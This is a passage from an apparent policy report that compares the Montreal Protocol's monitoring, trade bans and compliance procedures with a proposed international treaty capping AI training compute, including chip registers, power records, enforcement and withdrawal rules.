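More measurement from outside would help. Before the 2024 meeting, Canada and the United States drafted a decision, supported by the Environmental Investigation Agency, to pay for studies of new monitoring sites in regions with high production and few stations. It would also ask the Multilateral Fund to consider paying for some trial stations. A year earlier, a workshop on enforcement had recommended closing the gaps in monitoring, tightening reporting, improving licensing and independently checking importers and exporters.

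The lesson of HFC-23 for compute is to ask data centres to account for all their chip-hours. A data centre could report how many it had available and how many went to training, inference, repairs and idle time. A company hiding a training run would then have to record its hours under another use, where an inspector could look for them.

### What could stand in for the atmosphere

Measurements of the air cover all emitters, including undeclared factories, and the country under suspicion can't stop them. No single method of checking compute has both properties and also measures use. The table compares the main candidates, mostly following the ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten calculate.

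| Method | Capacity or use | Total or purpose | Available today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records and registers | Capacity | Total | Partly; a full register is feasible soon |
| Registers and inspections of data centres | Capacity, and use during visits | Some of both | Inspections yes; registers are incomplete |
| Satellite images | Capacity | Total | Yes, for sites above about 10 MW |
| Power records | Use | Rough total | Yes |
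| Cloud billing records | Use | Total, by customer | Yes, but not for a company's own chips |
| Counters on chips | Use | Total | Only in forms that owners could tamper with |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | Use | Purpose | Needs more research |

#### Chips and buildings

Sales records are the best starting point because a few factories make almost all the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. Many of the rest probably belong to small companies that a determined investigator could find, which leaves around a million unaccounted for.

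A million reference chips, used half the time, would provide 500,000 chip-years a year, enough for 31 large runs, though they are probably scattered among many owners. If a treaty tracked all new chips from the factory, the hidden stock would shrink as old chips wore out. But if chips lasted five years, the stock would lose only a fifth of its original size each year, while better algorithms might triple what each remaining chip could do.

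A register could also record where each chip is. To check a location, a server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 km away. One estimate in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the cost of such a system, with several dozen servers, at under $1 million over several years. This would help catch smuggling, but it wouldn't show what the chips were computing.

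Finding buildings is harder than tracing owners. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify sites that hold 15% of the world's advanced chips, though it looked only for large ones. Cooling equipment is what makes a data centre recognisable from above. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and often needs cooling towers, which are unusual for such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container.

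Only one open study supports the 10 MW figure. Its classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Because that sample is so small, the real detection limit may be lower, especially for intelligence agencies. It may also be higher if the owner hides the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out.

Whether this matters depends on the size of the run. A hidden site with 10,000 chips, busy half the time, would need more than three years for a run of 16,000 chip-years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the site could get the same result in about a year by starting one year from now, or in about four months by starting two years from now. A site with 100,000 chips, the top of the range, could do the run in four months today.

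#### Power

Power records come closer to measuring use, because a busy chip draws more electricity than an idle one. Utilities already meter large sites, and a government could convert the kilowatt-hours into a rough number of FLOP.

At 1.4 kW per chip, including cooling, a training run of 16,000 chip-years uses about 200 million kilowatt-hours, or roughly 0.3% of the 74 billion that all of A's training uses. Converting electricity use into an estimate of computation depends on the type of chip, the efficiency of the cooling and how hard the chips work, so an error of 2% would be a good result, but it would still leave room for seven runs of this size.

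Electricity use alone also can't identify AI. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories draw power day and night, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which can draw up to 500 MW. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no published study has measured how often a power-based method would mistake other work for AI training. This problem matters less at a declared data centre, where inspectors know what sort of chips are inside and can compare the electricity bill with the reported chip-hours.

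#### Counting on the chip

A counter on each chip would measure use directly, and there are three main designs. The cheapest adapts the counters that H100s already have, which owners could tamper with. The second spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which deducts from an authorised allowance and stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. The third puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the chip, where it monitors everything that goes in and out and erases its secret keys if someone opens the case.

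The sealed processor looks strongest against a government that wants to cheat, but nobody knows how much it would slow the chip down, and its protection depends entirely on one component. Only the first of the three designs would help with chips that companies have already installed. Since developers might need eight years to design and widely deploy a tamper-resistant counter, a treaty signed soon would have to begin without one.

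Even a perfect counter would give only the total compute used. To check what it was used for, an inspector could rerun part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. The inspector picks a few intervals at random, repeats the work on computers that both sides trust, and checks that the results match. Rerunning 1% of a large run would take 160 chip-years. The method is still immature, and it can only test runs that a developer has declared. It would work best alongside a full account of each site's chip-hours, which would expose undeclared runs.

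### The size of a detectable breach

How large a lie it takes to hide one run of 16,000 chip-years depends on the country.

| Country | Reported use (chip-years) | One hidden run as a share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000,000 | 0.27% |
| B | 2,000,000 | 0.8% |
| C | 50,000 | 32% |

To hide a run, C would have to under-report its total by almost a third, a larger error than the 25% rise in CFC-11 emissions that scientists detected remotely. A would have to under-report by only about 0.3%. No method in the earlier table can measure a national total that precisely, and honest bookkeeping mistakes would probably be larger. A national total can therefore show whether A is roughly keeping to its budget, but it can't rule out one more large run.

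Reports from each site would make a hidden run much easier to detect. Suppose A's 12 million chips are in 120 data centres with 100,000 chips each. A typical site uses 50,000 chip-years a year, and one hidden run would equal 32% of that, the same share as in C. Power records, inspections and the site's own logs would each have a reasonable chance of revealing it. If A split the run across 20 sites, the error at each would fall to 1.6% and be much harder to detect. But the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data for months, and inspectors could look for that traffic instead.

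Yearly reports would also arrive too late. Under the Protocol's deadline, a training run that lasted from January to April would not have to be reported until the end of September the following year, seventeen months after it ended. Sites above a certain size would need to report monthly or allow inspectors to stay there.

People with inside knowledge may be the best check on a deliberately hidden run. The measurements at Gosan and Hateruma pointed to two provinces, but reporters and campaigners had to talk to the foam industry to find out who was using CFC-11. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would protect whistleblowers. A large run needs engineers, electricians and people to order the chips, and any of them might talk. A secret military project would involve fewer such people and control them more strictly. As algorithms improve and runs need fewer chips,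 a small team also becomes easier to keep quiet.

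## Getting countries to join and responding to breaches

The Montreal Protocol was harsher on countries that stayed out than on members that broke its limits. Outsiders lost the right to trade in the controlled substances with members. A member that missed a limit usually got a plan for returning to compliance, and often money to carry it out.

### Entry into force

Under Article 16 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven countries, together accounting for two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. Otherwise, it would take effect 90 days after those conditions were met. It took effect on schedule. The consumption test meant that no country had to cut while most of its competitors were still free to expand. It also let the largest users block the treaty. The United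 States and the European Community each accounted for about a third of the world's CFCs, according to the Stimson Center, so the treaty could hardly start without both of them.

Countries could not get looser limits by joining late. Under Article 17, a late joiner immediately had to meet every limit then in force, though developing countries were given extra time. Article 18 forbids reservations, so no country could join while opting out of particular rules.

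For compute, the same test would be too easy to pass. In the invented example, A has 74.5% of the training compute, so A and ten countries with no chips could start the treaty without B. Any threshold between 76% and 99% would require both A and B. That would give B a veto, but A would probably soon leave a treaty without B anyway.

The gap before entry into force also matters more for compute. The Protocol took effect fifteen and a half months after governments adopted it. Compute growing 2.5-fold a year would more than triple in that time, and companies could hurry to finish runs that the treaty was about to ban. Signatories could agree to apply the limit on single runs provisionally from the day they sign, which international law allows.

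### The ban on trade with outsiders

Article 4 brought in the trade bans in stages:

- From January 1990, members could not import CFCs or halons from countries outside the treaty.
- From January 1993, they could not export them to those countries either.
- In 1991 the Parties listed products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosols and insulation boards. Members then had to stop importing these from outsiders too.

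The article also required members to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-member countries, and to refuse new subsidies, loans or insurance for building CFC plants there.

The negotiators also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. The Parties later decided this wasn't feasible, since a customs officer can't tell how a factory cleaned a circuit board.

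Paragraph 8 of the article lets members trade with an outsider if the Meeting of the Parties finds that the outsider meets all the limits and has submitted data to prove it. Paragraph 9 treats a country as an outsider for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted, so the trade bans also push existing members to ratify amendments. The bans for HFCs begin in 2033, which gives the 26 Parties that had not ratified the Kigali Amendment by January 2026 several years to do so.

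### Why joining became the best choice

The economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade bans made joining each country's best choice once enough others had joined. Without the bans, each country would have gained by letting others protect the ozone layer while it went on using cheap CFCs.

Suppose there are 101 identical countries. Complying costs each one $10 million a year more than it gains from its own cuts. Each country also earns $250,000 a year from trade in CFCs and related goods with each of its trading partners, and members trade only with members.

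| Other countries that have joined | Yearly cost of staying out | Yearly cost of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $35 million |
| 40 | $10 million | $25 million |
| 70 | $17.5 million | $17.5 million |
| 90 | $22.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 100 | $25 million | $10 million |

A country that stays out loses its trade with members. A country that joins loses its trade with the remaining outsiders, and joining also costs it $10 million. Countries do better outside a treaty with fewer than 70 members, so a small treaty tends to fall apart, but once it has more than 70 they do better inside, and it grows until every country has joined. Requiring a minimum number of ratifications before the treaty takes effect helps because no country has to bear the losses of joining until enough others have agreed to join.

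The threat also has to be believable, since a trade ban hurts the countries that impose it. Barrett argues that members had their own reason to enforce this one, because without it CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their output back to members. That would have taken jobs from members and undone their cuts.

South Korea is the usual example of a country that joined because of the trade bans, since it exported cars and refrigerators. Barrett's argument fits China and India less well, because they could make their own CFCs and had large home markets. China joined only after the 1990 agreement on the Multilateral Fund. The argument also doesn't explain why the treaty got started. The United States expected the health benefits of its own cuts to exceed their cost, so it had reason to act even without the threat of trade bans.

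### Refusing chips to outsiders

A ban on selling AI chips to non-members could give countries a much stronger reason to join than the Protocol's ban on selling CFCs to non-members did. About fifteen companies made CFCs when the negotiations began, according to a count cited by the Stimson Center, and other countries could build their own plants. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and a country that wanted to replace TSMC would also need ASML's machines and a source of high-bandwidth memory.

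The number of members would therefore matter less than which countries joined. In the CFC example, 70 countries had to join before the ban began to work. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could probably cut most of the world off from chips by themselves.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would by default bar sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members, and would require authorization for sales of other advanced chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need approval from both the United States and China, because a country could build factories as a member and then leave. Non-members could still rent chips in members' data centres, where inspectors would watch for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues note that members could also cut off this access and access to AI models. Banning everything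 made with the help of AI would be as impractical as the ban on circuit boards.

Taiwan would need special treatment because most governments don't recognize it as a state, so it could not sign. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts inspections. Under a similar arrangement, a clause like the Protocol's paragraph 8 would let members keep buying Taiwanese chips.

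Cutting off chip sales would act slowly on a country that already has chips. Suppose B stays out of the agreement, with 4 million chips that are busy half the time and last five years. After two years without new ones, B would still have 2.4 million, enough for 75 runs a year of 5 × 10^26 FLOP each. But if its compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, B would have only a tenth of what it had expected. A government that is planning ahead would see that as a large loss, but the cutoff would do little to stop one that wants to do a single forbidden run now.

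B's decision would also depend on what it would gain by joining. If the budget limited training but not inference, members could keep buying chips to run existing models, while an outsider's hospitals and businesses would have to share a shrinking stock. If members' supply were also tight, B would gain much less by joining.

### How well export controls are holding

Governments have some experience with restricting chip sales, since the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Smugglers have still brought some in. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. If 140,000 chips were busy half the time, they would provide 70,000 chip-years a year, which is more than country C uses and enough for four large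 runs.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is more powerful than the chips Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell to China. A supplier that loses billions of dollars in sales has a strong reason to ask for exceptions. China, meanwhile, has discouraged its companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips, because it wants them to use Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's supply chain already produces some notable AI chips.

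The controls have probably slowed China without stopping it. Finke (2026) puts Chinese models around seven months behind American ones. If effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year, seven months corresponds to about a fivefold difference. Some of the gap may have other causes, but it would be larger if Chinese developers had not become good at saving compute.

This is weak evidence about a treaty that included China. Most known smuggling goes to China, so its membership would remove the biggest market for smuggled chips and bring its chipmakers under the same ban. If China stayed out, the embargo would have to work against the country best able to replace what it lost.

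### The procedure for breaches

The 1987 text left the response to breaches for later. The Parties agreed on a procedure in Copenhagen in 1992, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). A case starts when one Party complains about another, when the secretariat raises a problem it finds in the yearly reports, or when a country reports itself after concluding that it can't comply despite its best efforts.

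The case then goes to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten Parties from different regions. It examines the figures, invites the country to explain them, and tries to agree on a plan with yearly targets. A country that was using 100 tonnes when its limit was 60 might promise to use 85 tonnes next year, 70 the year after and 60 in the third year. The committee can only recommend the plan, and the Meeting of the Parties decides whether to adopt it.

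When a country breaches the treaty, the Parties can offer help, such as money, equipment or training for customs officers. They can also issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including its rights to trade in the chemicals, transfer quota or receive money from the Fund. A typical decision combines help with a caution. The other Parties continue aid and treat the country as a member in good standing as long as it meets its targets, but warn that they may ask exporters to stop supplying the chemical if it misses them.

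Responding to a breach takes time. A country accused by another Party has three months to reply. The committee usually meets twice a year and the Parties once. A country that exceeded its limit in January 2024 did not have to submit its report for that year until the end of September 2025, and the Parties could not act on it before their meeting that November, 22 months after the breach.

### Russia and its neighbours

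The first major test came in May 1995, when Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland told the other Parties that they might be unable to meet the 1996 deadline for ending CFCs. Russia was the most serious case, because it had large CFC factories and exported some of their output. The Soviet economy had collapsed, and the successor states had little money to convert factories. They did not count as developing countries under Article 5, so they had no right to a delay or to money from the Multilateral Fund. The committee treated the five countries' statement as a self-report of possible non-compliance.

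In December 1995 the Parties adopted a separate decision for each country. Russia had to supply the missing details of its plan and report on its progress every year. The Parties also restricted its CFC exports, mainly to other former Soviet states. Russia objected to the restrictions, but the Parties adopted the decision anyway. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, financed the conversion. Donors waited for the committee's view before releasing the money, which gave the committee far more influence than its power to issue cautions did.

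Russian factories were still making CFCs in 1998. That year the World Bank collected pledges of about $19 million from ten governments to close them, and the Parties agreed on yearly targets for Russia and eight other countries, including Ukraine, Uzbekistan and the Baltic states. Russia ended production on 20 December 2000, almost five years late. Most of the other former Soviet states stopped using CFCs within about two years of that date.

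The approach eventually worked, and it kept Russia inside a treaty it might otherwise have ignored. The procedure's own contribution is unclear, since the economic collapse had already cut demand for CFCs and foreign governments paid to close the factories. But the delay also kept smugglers supplied.

If C broke a compute treaty and took five years to return to compliance, it could do fifteen runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the meantime. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, each of the last few runs would be equivalent to 81 runs of that size today.

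### The caseload since then

Dozens of countries have gone through the procedure since 1995. Many were developing countries that exceeded their first limits in the years after 1999, and most of them returned to compliance under a plan. The Parties have rarely, if ever, formally suspended a country's rights.

The caseload has recently grown again. In July 2025 the committee needed a two-day meeting for the first time since 2015 (Ozone Secretariat, 2025), and it met for two days again that autumn. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *ImpCom75 recommendations*, Armenia, Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe had not reported their 2024 figures by 31 October, which by itself put them in breach. The Meeting of the Parties that November adopted decisions on breaches by North Korea, Mali, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, among others. The Ozone Secretariat reports that all three were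 back on the committee's agenda in 2026.

More cases may follow as the HFC limits take effect. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2025) counted 14 countries, of the 122 that had reported data, that used more HFCs than their baselines in 2023 or 2024. Only the 2024 figures could be breaches, because the freeze began that year. One of the 14, Saint Lucia, had received a deferral until 2026.

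A political dispute over who should represent Eastern Europe on the committee delayed the November 2025 meeting, according to IISD, the institute that publishes the bulletin.

Most of these countries use tiny amounts, and their cases arose from their own reports or their failure to report. The illegal CFC-11 in China was a far bigger breach, but the Parties dealt with it mostly outside the procedure, because secret factories don't appear in a country's reported figures. In a second briefing, EIA (2025) questions whether the treaty's institutions are still fit for purpose and cites a 2019 paper by the secretariat on how the procedure handles illegal production.

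### A breach that could finish in months

Exceeding a yearly budget calls for a different response than doing a forbidden run. Suppose country A exceeds its budget by 2%, or 120,000 chip-years, because several companies misjudged their needs. If every run stayed under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, responding as patiently as under the Protocol would do little harm. The treaty could subtract the excess from A's next budget, perhaps with a penalty. Countries would also be more willing to report such mistakes if they expected a plan for returning to compliance rather than a punishment.

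A forbidden run leaves much less time to respond. If C put all its chips on one run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would finish in about four months. If another country noticed after one month, the three months the Protocol allows for a reply would take up all the remaining time. The response process in the MIRI draft is much faster.

| Step | Montreal Protocol | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a complaint | Within three months | Acknowledgement within 36 hours, explanation within 5 days |
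| Inspection | No compulsory inspections | Access within 24 hours of the council's decision |
| Who decides | Meeting of the Parties, once a year | Council of the United States and China, at any time |
| Possible responses | Aid, cautions, loss of treaty rights | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions, "Protective Actions" |

Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but would allow five days for an explanation instead of ten. While inspectors wait for access, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The proposed "Protective Actions" include cyberattacks on a project, seizing its chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centre. A member with credible evidence could act without the council's approval, and the council would review the action afterwards.

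The draft is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Surprise inspections and any finding of a breach need both countries' agreement, so either could block a case against itself. Inspectors already stationed at declared data centres would still see a good deal, and each country could refuse to approve the other's runs. But if one went ahead regardless, the other would be left mainly with sanctions or force. The draft also suggests appealing to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

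Force is a poor response to a breach by a nuclear-armed state. It is also disputed whether international law allows a strike to prevent a danger that has not yet appeared. Scher and colleagues argue that openly threatening force would deter cheating and let the treaty set conditions on its use. An open threat could also give a government cover for an attack it wanted to make for other reasons.

Automatic penalties would fill part of the gap. A treaty could stop chip deliveries to any country that refused an inspection, unless nearly all the other members voted to continue them. The accused country could not veto the penalty, and no government would have to take the first step against a powerful rival. But the country could still carry out training runs on chips it already had.

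Shared control of the chips could stop a breach while it is under way. Scher and colleagues mention a switch that lets each side permanently shut down the other's clusters, and chips that work only while several countries keep renewing their licences. If licences lasted 30 days, the other countries could stop country C's four-month run within a month of discovering it. Finke also discusses such arrangements but assumes that they will not exist, which leaves damage to a country's reputation as the main penalty for cheating. Tamper-resistant controls would take years to develop, and chips already installed might lack them. A country could also withhold a licence in an unrelated quarrel, cutting off computing for a rival's hospitals as well as its training runs. Requiring only two of three licensing countries to approve each renewal would reduce that risk.

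### Leaving the treaty

A country that left the Montreal Protocol would lose its trade in the controlled substances, because Article 4 would apply to it as soon as its withdrawal took effect. This may help explain why no country has left. Leaving a compute treaty with a chip embargo would bring a similar loss, though a country with a large stock of chips would feel it only gradually.

Finke recommends that countries give four months' notice before withdrawing, which is short, but about a quarter of the 86 agreements in a survey he cites allow less. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, and the country must give as its reason that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would also have to hand over or disable all its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment, which would address the worry that a country could start a forbidden run on the day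 it left.

A small country might comply with this rule, but a large one that had decided to leave would be unlikely to destroy its AI industry first. The threat of sanctions did not stop North Korea from leaving the NPT and testing nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could instead put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. A and B would then have to trust the host countries, and each would probably worry about the other's influence there.

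## Judging how much the quotas achieved

No country has left the Montreal Protocol, and its 198 Parties have ended about 99% of the production and consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it lists. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Supporters of a compute budget tend to credit the quotas, but use of the chemicals might have fallen anyway as consumers gave up spray cans, governments passed their own laws and companies found better products.

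EPA calculated in 2020 that phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals would prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths in the United States, compared with a world in which nobody limited them. Without the treaty, some countries would probably have limited them and others would not, so estimates like this don't settle how much the quotas achieved.

### Whether the early cuts would have happened anyway

Countries write their own treaties, so they can choose to promise only what they already planned to do. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that countries mostly keep their treaty commitments, but argued that this is often because the commitments require little of them. For example, every country would have complied with a treaty that let it make twice the CFCs it planned to make. A better measure of what a treaty achieves is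 its depth, their term for how much it changes what countries would otherwise have done.

Economic theory also gave reasons to expect the Protocol to add little to the cuts countries would have made without it. Barrett, who later stressed the trade bans, argued in 1994 that a treaty without an outside enforcer attracts many members only if cuts cost little compared with their benefits, in which case most countries would make them anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, quote his conclusion that the Protocol "may not have increased global net benefits substantially".

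Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested this idea on the cuts countries made in the late 1980s, before the limits applied. If each country does what suits it best, given what the others are doing, cuts should rise roughly in a straight line with national income. They found almost exactly that pattern, after allowing for differences such as political freedom and latitude (ozone loss is worst near the poles).

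However, Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that many of the emission figures were estimates used to fill gaps in the record, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to UNEP. The gap-filling method alone seemed to create the link with income. When he repeated the test with UNEP's data, the linear relationship disappeared.

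Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments at the time had only the older figures to act on. They also warned that UNEP's figures include stockpiles, so a company that built up stocks before switching to substitutes would look as if it had cut less than it really had. The point about stockpiles is fair, but the first reply is weak, because what governments believed may explain their decisions but isn't evidence of how much they cut.

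Companies knew by 1987 that limits were coming, so a country's early cut could have been a free choice or a response to the treaty. Even with good data, a correlation between early cuts and income couldn't show which it was.

### What the United States stood to gain

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2007) explains the American role by costs and benefits, and reproduces EPA's estimates from the 1980s. EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion whether or not any other country joined. The table gives the benefits after subtracting that cost, in 1985 dollars, and the ozone loss that EPA projected.

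| | No controls | United States acts alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit to the United States | none | $1,352 billion | $3,554 billion |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would have gained from making the cuts even if every other country had refused. Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Leading studies suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States more than it would gain, even if every party complied. The United States did not ratify it, and many of the countries that did were missing their targets when Sunstein wrote.

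Had the United States acted alone, it would have saved only one percentage point of ozone by 2100, because other countries' production would have kept growing. Acting alone would have been worthwhile mainly because it delayed the damage. American self-interest therefore explains why the United States pushed for a treaty, but the recovery of the ozone layer depended on countries for which the benefits of cutting production less clearly exceeded the costs. Sunstein notes that Europe wanted only a freeze in 1987 and that developing countries would not cut without payment.

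EPA's estimate of the benefits, about 170 times the cost, also depends heavily on its assumptions. It counts skin cancers up to 2165 and gives future lives nearly as much weight as present ones. Sunstein's rough global estimate, based on a Canadian study, covers only the years to 2060 and puts the benefits at nearly five times the cost. The benefits comfortably exceed the cost in both estimates, but only EPA's makes the decision look easy, and figures like EPA's persuaded the Reagan administration.

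### A world without the treaty

Swanson and Mason tried to estimate what countries would have done without the Protocol. They measured how CFC production changed with income in about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, when governments knew about the risk to ozone but had no binding limits. Production per person rose as countries got richer, then began to fall at about $16,000 a head in 1986 dollars (Mason and Swanson give $16,050 in *A Kuznets curve analysis of ozone-depleting substances*, 2003). Only the United States and Canada were near or above that level in the sample in 1988.

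They then projected the same relationship forward to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. By 2050, world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 would have been 2.3 to 2.8 times its 1988 level. The richest countries would have stopped on their own around 2020, about 24 years after the treaty's deadline. The poorest group's share of production would have grown from under 20% to over 75%. On this evidence, most of the treaty's long-run effect came from countries that had not yet begun to use CFCs heavily.

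The projection is uncertain because it extends 13 years of data over six decades. It also assumes that governments would not have responded to new evidence after 1988, but some surely would have, since the Antarctic ozone hole was growing and researchers had just confirmed its cause. On the other hand, the data leave out China and any country that started production later, so the model misses some of the growth that the treaty prevented. The factor of nearly three is a guess, but it is hard to believe that India and China would have given up cheap refrigerants unprompted in 2010.

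The idea that the treaty merely recorded existing plans fits the 1987 text, but not the complete phase-out of CFCs that governments agreed on in London three years later. The sceptical models also leave out the treaty's bans on trade with countries that had not joined. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, studied which countries ratified the treaty and rejected free riding as an explanation of their decisions, as one would expect if countries lost something by staying out.

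### Whether substitutes were ready

The treaty looks less impressive if companies already had replacements for CFCs. Sunstein believes that American producers had made significant progress on replacements by 1986, and some European officials suspected at the time that the producers had secretly finished developing them.

DeSombre disagrees. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 and started again in 1986, when negotiations were under way. That year the American industry's lobby group said that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available "in the foreseeable future". When substitutes arrived, many sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced, and companies could sell them only because customers would soon have no choice.

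In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023), Dugoua tested whether the treaty spurred work on CFC substitutes. She counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 molecules experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. There were few before 1987, and the number was not rising. To rule out a general boom in chemistry, she compared the substitutes with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, such as benzene and formaldehyde. Relative to those, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% after the treaty and articles by about 500%. A second method, which builds a closer match from a weighted mix of the comparison chemicals, gives increases of 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

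Dugoua found that patenting of substitutes rose gradually over several years after the treaty. If companies had been hiding finished substitutes, they would have rushed to patent them once the treaty created a market. Chemists already knew the molecules, some of them since the 1930s, but companies lacked cheap large-scale production, safety tests and equipment that worked with them.

The treaty's effect is harder to separate from that of the ozone hole. Scientists reported the hole in 1985 and tied it to CFCs in March 1988, so the news reached chemical companies at about the same time as the treaty. Benzene makers had no such news to react to. Dugoua tested whether consumer pressure was responsible and found a similar rise in patents for molecules that consumers never encounter. But the hole also made strict national laws more likely, and companies might have done some of the same research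 in response to those laws without a treaty. The evidence is strong that substitutes were not ready and fairly strong that the treaty sped up their development.

Dugoua also explains how a modest treaty led to a strict one. Companies could make the first cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs and wasting less. The remaining uses, such as air conditioning, needed new chemicals at an uncertain price. A binding first limit gave companies a reason to research them, and that research lowered the expected cost, so governments could then agree to stricter limits.

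It is impossible to say how much of this the quotas achieved. DeSombre reports that some people credit the American tax more than the limits, since by the mid-1990s it had tripled the price of many ozone-depleting chemicals. She adds that the United States would probably not have had the tax without the treaty. The Fund, the trade bans and the quotas all pushed countries to use less of these chemicals, and no study has separated their effects.

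### How compute compares

Longden, in *Going Forward by Looking Backwards on the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, attributes the treaty's success to four conditions: a supportive industry, a leading country that already had its own law, affordable substitutes, and a scientific explanation that governments accepted. The table compares these and three other conditions with those for compute. Country A in the invented example uses 6 million chip-years a year.

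| Condition | CFCs around 1987 | Compute in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | About 15 companies | One company makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips |
| Industry's interest | Producers could sell the substitutes | Chipmakers would lose sales unless inference stayed free |
| Leading country's law | United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 | European Union puts duties on large models but doesn't cap compute |
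| Substitutes | Costly at first, harmless or less harmful to ozone | Better algorithms, which keep the danger |
| Scientific explanation | Known mechanism, measured ozone loss | Experts disagree about how likely a disaster is |
| Cost of the limit | $21 billion in total for the United States, by EPA's estimate | A spends about $78 billion a year on training |
| Military value | Some military uses, little advantage in having more | Governments expect an advantage over rivals |

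Chip supply is more concentrated than CFC supply ever was, which makes a limit on compute easier to enforce but does not make governments want one.

Cutting compute would cost far more than phasing out CFCs did. EPA's $21 billion for the whole phase-out is a little over $60 billion in today's money. At $13,000 per chip-year, A's companies spend more than $60 billion on training every year, and they would not do so unless they expected to earn more from it. Halving A's budget would therefore cost it at least $39 billion a year. Sunstein observes that CFCs were not especially profitable for DuPont, which makes the company's change of position in 1986 easier to understand.

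If a budget covered training but not inference, chipmakers would be in a position partly like DuPont's. They could keep selling chips to run existing models, and might not fight the limit very hard. American CFC producers also supported an international agreement because they expected strict rules at home and did not want foreign rivals to escape them. AI companies that expect limits from their own governments could support an international limit for the same reason.

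The ozone case had no real equivalent of the military rivalry over AI. Armed forces used halons and CFCs, but having more halon than its neighbour did not make a country correspondingly safer. A government that believes advanced AI will decide the next war has reason to fear a limit that its rival might evade, even if it also fears the technology.

Sunstein's question, whether a country would gain by acting alone, has no clear answer for A. If each large run carried its own one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, A could lower the yearly chance from about 40% to 12% by stopping all its runs, as long as B and C did not take over the work. That might be worth a very large sacrifice. If instead the first competent run did the harm, A would give up its lead and be hardly any safer. Governments don't know which case they are in, whereas the United States in 1987 had a table showing that it would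 gain by acting alone.

### Was ozone simply an easy problem?

A commenter on Dlal's (2024) Effective Altruism Forum post praising the treaty argued that people draw too much comfort from it. The commenter called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because there were few factories and easy substitutes, and said it was a poor guide to climate change or AI. DeSombre makes a more careful version of the argument. She thinks ozone was unusual because the chemicals were specific and man-made, their uses were limited, and governments could align the industry's interests with a phase-out. But she also shows that the problem didn't look easy beforehand, when nobody had proved the damage and companies said there were no good replacements.

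Another reply in the forum thread pointed out that AI is concentrated too, with only a handful of companies, all in one country, having leading models, so a government could pause them for a while fairly easily. That was a reasonable description of the frontier in 2024, but it is less reassuring now that Chinese models are around seven months behind, by Finke's estimate. A pause by one government would last only as long as that government accepted a shrinking lead.

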